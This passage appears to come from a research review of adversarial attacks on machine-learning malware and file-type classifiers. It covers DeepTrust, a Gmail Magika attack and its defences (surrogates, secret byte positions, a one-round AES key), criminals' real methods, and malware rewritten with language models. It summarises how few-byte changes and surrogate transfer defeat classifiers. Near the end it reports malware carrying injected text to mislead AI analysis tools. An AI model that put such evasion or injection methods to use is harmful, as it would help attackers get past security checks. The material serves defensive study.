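*DeepTrust* attributes the sequence's advantage to the differences between the networks. Three of the four pairs fit this explanation, because the sequence gained more at 25 changes when its networks' scores were less alike. In the fourth pair, the sequence caught 82.2% of unaltered malware, but one of its networks caught 84.2% alone. The published rule makes that impossible, so those figures may come from a different training run or set of thresholds.

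It is more informative to compare the full DeepTrust system with its own stronger network. Alone, that network caught 47.0% of malware at 25 changes and 12.4% at 100, while DeepTrust caught 43.3% and 19.9%. The network's false-positive rate of 1.7% would have disqualified it. The sequence therefore brought false positives under the limit and improved detection under the heaviest attack, but slightly reduced detection under the lightest.

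DeepTrust has not yet been tested against an attack designed for its sequence of networks. The competition ran the same attack code on every entrant, using the score each detector returned. DeepTrust's score can jump when a different network supplies it. For example, if the stronger network's score falls from 0.79 to 0.77, the returned score may rise to 0.95 because it now comes from the weaker network. A change that brought the app closer to evasion would then look like a failure. Some of the measured robustness may therefore come from misleading the search, and an attack that accounts for both networks could find evasive apps that the competition's attack missed.

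## A production case and evidence from real attackers

The ELSA competition tested each detector on its own. In a working service, a detector is one component of a larger system, and an attacker may find it easier to mislead a different component. Nasr and colleagues studied such a case in Gmail with Google engineers and published the study in October 2025.

### How Gmail sorts attachments

Gmail handles too many attachments to run its most advanced malware scanners on all of them. A fast signature check first looks for known malware. Other software then identifies the file's type, and Gmail sends the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDF documents or Windows programs. One of the tools that identify file types is Magika, a neural network that Google has released as open source.

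Google adopted Magika because it identified files better than fixed rules did. It raised the F1 score by 12% and allowed specialised document scanners to examine 11% more files. Its developers had warned that they did not design it to resist adversarial examples, but Gmail relied on it for some file types. If Magika misidentifies a malicious file, the file goes to the wrong scanner, which may miss the threat that the right one would have caught. An attacker can therefore try to fool Magika instead of the specialised scanner, which is harder to fool.

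When the study began, Gmail used the same Magika model parameters that Google had published, so anyone could prepare a white-box attack. Nasr and colleagues tested one on seven common file formats, allowing only changes that kept each file valid. Changing 13 bytes misled Magika in 90% of cases. So few bytes were enough partly because Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, and 13 bytes are about 0.8% of that.

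These percentages measure misidentified files, not malware that reached a victim. With Gmail's permission, the researchers also sent one malicious file through the whole system to their own account. They chose a file that popular antivirus products did not detect, and the demonstration depended on details of how Gmail handles attachments. It shows that a weakness in Magika could defeat the larger system, but one file is not enough to estimate a success rate. Nasr and colleagues confirm that Google has since deployed a fix in Gmail, and the published attack no longer works.

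### Using a private model

The researchers wanted to make Magika hard enough to mislead that it would no longer be the weakest part of the system, but did not try to make it fully robust. Each defence they tried gives Gmail a private model that differs from the public one. The attacker in their tests has the public model and its training code, knows which defence Gmail uses, and can collect similar data to train surrogates. The attack then succeeds only if adversarial examples transfer to the private model.

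The simplest defence is to train the same network again and keep the new version private. Training involves random choices, so the second model has different parameters. An attacker with one surrogate, limited to 10 bytes, succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 90% in a direct attack on the model. The protection weakened when the attacker trained more surrogates and looked for changes that misled all of them at once, and with enough surrogates the attack worked almost as well as a direct one.

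Changing the private model's architecture also helped against an attacker who had only the public model. The attack became more effective again when the attacker used surrogates with a variety of architectures.

The next defence changed the preprocessing so that the private model still read 1,536 bytes, but from secret positions that differed somewhat from the public model's. Attacks built on a single surrogate transferred poorly, but when the researchers trained up to 4,096 surrogates, each with its own guess at the positions, the success rate rose above 90%. An attacker who could also test files on the private model needed less computing, because the tests narrowed down the guesses.

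All three defences are attractive because they generally leave accuracy on ordinary files unchanged. But all three are weak because an attacker can imitate the defender's choices. There are only so many sensible ways to build a file-type model, and a large collection of surrogates can cover enough of them.

### Adversarial training and dissimilar gradients

Nasr and colleagues also trained a private model on files altered to mislead the public one. This may have given weaker protection than standard adversarial training, in which the attack targets the model being trained. The training helped against small changes, but attacks succeeded almost every time once the changes exceeded the limit used in training.

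The defence also lowered Magika's accuracy on unaltered files, from 99% to 97% with a training budget of 10 bytes and to below 90% with a budget of 15. These errors are mistakes about file type, not false malware alarms, but each one can send a file to the wrong scanner. The researchers did not pursue the method further.

Another defence targets the similarity between two models' gradients, which helps attacks transfer. Hong and colleagues had proposed a method called similarity unpairing, which makes the gradients differ on purpose. The developer adjusts the public model to minimise

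*L* + λ × *C*,

where *L* is the model's ordinary loss, *C* is the cosine similarity between the gradients of the public and private models, and λ sets how much the similarity counts. The first term keeps the public model accurate and the second makes it a poor surrogate.

The public model stayed about as accurate as before, and attacks based on it alone transferred less often. However, an attacker who trained more models with the same method needed to change far fewer bytes to reach a 90% success rate. The defender controls only the gradients of the model it publishes, and attackers can train their own surrogates.

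### A secret key

The defence that Google deployed transforms every input with a secret key before it reaches the model. It applies part of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used method of encrypting data in 16-byte blocks. Full AES scrambles each block in at least ten rounds of substitution and mixing, after which changing one bit of the input changes the whole block unpredictably. A classifier could learn very little from data scrambled this thoroughly.

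Nasr and colleagues therefore use a single round. One round leaves enough of a pattern for the private model to recognise file types, but a surrogate trained with a different key learns from quite different inputs. They report that one round has little effect on accuracy but more rounds reduce it significantly. The transformation adds less than a microsecond per file.

To test the defence, the researchers trained 512 surrogates with different keys and searched for changes that misled all of them. With 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded against the private model only 20% of the time. Some of those successes may not be due to transfer, because changing many bytes at random also caused errors.

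The paper's summary compares this result with the original 90% at 13 bytes, but the original attacker had the exact model and the later one did not. Retraining alone had already cut the success rate to 35% at 10 bytes against an attacker with one surrogate. The better evidence for the key is that hundreds of surrogates failed to restore the attack, although they had restored it against the simpler defences.

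The tests of the key were less demanding in that they used fewer surrogates; the attack on secret byte positions used up to eight times as many. More surrogates would probably help an attacker less against the key, because there are far too many possible keys to sample. Still, the result covers only one kind of attack and doesn't guarantee robustness, and a single round of AES lacks the security of the full cipher.

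### What secrecy buys

A secret key is better than a secret design because the rest of the system can be public. Nasr and colleagues released the code for their defence, so outside researchers can examine it without learning Gmail's key. Google can also keep publishing Magika. According to the study, the open-source version no longer helps an attacker mislead the private one.

If the key leaked, Google could choose another, but it would also have to train a new model because the old one learned from inputs transformed with the old key. Someone who obtained both the key and the private model could carry out a white-box attack, which is outside the defence's stated scope. The protection therefore depends on keeping both from thieves and dishonest insiders.

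Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that even without a leaked key, an attacker with a large query budget could search for evasive files on the live system. This is harder on Gmail than on a scanning service that returns a score, because the sender learns little more than whether a message arrived. But the results on query attacks show that some attacks on malware detectors need only a few verdicts. Adversarial examples made on quite different models might also transfer.

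It is also unclear whether the method would suit a malware classifier. The researchers suspect it works for Magika because file types differ so much that their patterns survive one round of scrambling. Malicious and benign programs of the same type often differ more subtly, so the loss in accuracy could be much larger.

### Do criminals compute gradients?

The attack on Magika used gradients, which require access to the model or a good surrogate. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that criminals have little reason to go to this trouble. Anderson had helped create EMBER, and Pierazzi, another co-author, had helped develop the PK-Greedy attack, both described earlier.

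Their argument is mainly economic. Criminals choose the cheapest method that works, and defenders prioritise the attacks they are most likely to face. Packing, for example, is readily available. *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations* (2025) describes packing services that charge by subscription or by use, and notes that real malware often uses custom packers. A criminal can pay for such a service without knowing anything about machine learning.

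However, packing does not reliably evade classifiers. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) points out that malware in training datasets is packed much more often than benign software, so classifiers learn to associate packing with malware and may flag a packed file even when its contents are hidden. This gives criminals some reason to look for subtler methods, but only if classifiers block enough packed files to make the extra work worthwhile.

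Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no real cases involving adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the system gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks known for decades.

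This is useful evidence about what defeats a commercial detector, but the researchers examined pages that scored close to the threshold. They would have missed adversarial examples that scored far on the benign side, as well-designed ones may. The study also concerns web pages, and malware authors may behave differently.

The lack of a recorded attack is weak evidence that none happened. If an attack succeeds, the victim may never learn that a classifier was involved. Even when analysts recover the file, they can rarely tell whether its author chose a change by following a gradient, by trial and error or by luck. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that they "cannot prove it (yet)" either way.

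In a 2021 competition, participants tried to get phishing pages past a detector in as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing, not on gradient methods. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that query counts are a poor measure of an attacker's effort if they ignore time. The same criticism applies to most query results for malware.

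Public lists of real attacks on machine learning can exaggerate the problem. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases drawn mainly from a catalogue kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. In some cases, academics had attacked a real system without malice. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a criminal wanted, or ordinary security measures would largely have dealt with it.

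*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it is not independent evidence.

The Gmail study is the best counterexample to the economic argument, but it does not contradict the claim about what criminals have done. Misleading Magika took less work than hiding malware from a specialised scanner because the exact model was public, so a gradient attack can be the easier option when a system depends on an open-source component. Nasr and colleagues add that an attacker could use much the same strategy with random trials instead of gradients.

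Criminals undoubtedly alter malware to avoid detection, so the debate is about their methods. If they mostly use trial and error, black-box tests with few queries are closer to real attacks than white-box tests. Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that a defence can be worthwhile even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Gmail's secret key is an example of such a defence.

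### Malware rewritten with language models

Malware that changes its own code to avoid detection dates from the early 1990s. The security company Arete explains that early examples mostly changed how they encrypted or disguised themselves, and did not gain new code or functions. A language model can instead write a different program that does the same job.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, a program designed to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its code repeatedly. Its developer had switched off the self-update function, and the program could not yet compromise a victim's device. The February 2026 report adds HONESTCUE, which gets part of its code from Gemini while it runs. The May 2026 report describes two more malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, which contain filler code that a language model wrote to disguise their purpose.

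Two other reports cover malware found on company computers. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers a ransomware family called FunkSec. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) covers a script that the security company Huntress recovered after a break-in.

| Malware | Role of the language model | Use in real attacks |
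|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Meant to rewrite the program repeatedly | None seen; still experimental |
| HONESTCUE | Supplies part of the code during use | Probably a proof of concept |
| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | Wrote filler code | Russia-linked attacks on Ukrainian organisations |
| FunkSec | Probably wrote some of the code | Reached customers' computers |
| Script recovered by Huntress | Wrote a script that maps a company's network | One intrusion in June 2026 |

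These cases show that attackers use language models to disguise malware, but not that they are targeting machine-learning classifiers. Google believes PROMPTFLUX's rewriting was probably meant to evade signatures, and a rewritten program can do that without fooling a model trained on broader features. SC Media likewise describes the one-off script as a problem for signature-based antivirus, and recommends detection based on what a program does.

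The filler code in CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM is closer to the attacks that researchers study, many of which also add harmless material. But researchers choose their additions by the effect on a detector's score. Google inferred the filler's purpose from the code itself, which does not show whether the malware's developers tested it on a classifier.

One VirusTotal account submitted many HONESTCUE samples with small changes between them, and Google Threat Intelligence Group suggests that the malware's author may have been checking which versions antivirus products caught. That would be a simple query attack, done by hand and without gradients.

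### How much AI-written malware gets through

Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and searched for them in its customers' records. Twelve had reached a customer's computer, and the company's products detected and blocked all 12. Most of the others were research code, samples used to test security products, or ordinary malware that borrowed the name of an AI product. Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how people write malware but not how it behaves when it runs, and that existing defences therefore still work.

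The result is reassuring about those 12 samples, but it provides little evidence about malware that evades detection, because Unit 42 started from samples that somebody had already identified. It was also assessing its own company's products. Most of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, and some of the others were included because of AI-themed advertising or their place in a wider campaign. The records end in June 2025, before Google discovered HONESTCUE, and language models have become much better at programming since then.

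The most widespread of the 12 samples reached more than 50 organisations. Static analysis did not flag it at first because it was signed with a real certificate. Unit 42's products caught it through other signs, including contents that looked packed or encrypted. The case supports the argument that attackers can get past a static check by simple means, and shows the value of using several kinds of check.

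Analysts may not recognise AI-written malware. For *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, Zorz (2026) interviewed Lindsay Kaye of the security company HUMAN Security, who had not knowingly analysed malware written entirely by AI in her current job. Kaye still sees conventional tools for disguising code, and says it is hard to tell whether a person or a model came up with a custom technique. The clearest change she reports is that advertising-fraud campaigns that once used tens of apps now use hundreds. So many new programs could cause drift for a classifier even if nobody designed them to evade it.

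There is firmer evidence that criminals target AI systems that read code. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes 84 malware samples containing text meant to mislead language models that analyse files, an attack that requires no gradients. It reports that the best techniques worked in about 35% of test runs but were always detectable.

Language models could also weaken the economic argument. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued that the main expense is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving an obvious common mark, rather than calculating an adversarial example. Coding models reduce the cost of such engineering, so methods that were not worth a criminal's time in 2023 may become worthwhile. In its February 2026 report, Google said it had not yet seen state-backed hackers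 gain breakthrough capabilities from AI, and Unit 42 likewise saw no meaningful shift in what AI-enabled attackers could do.
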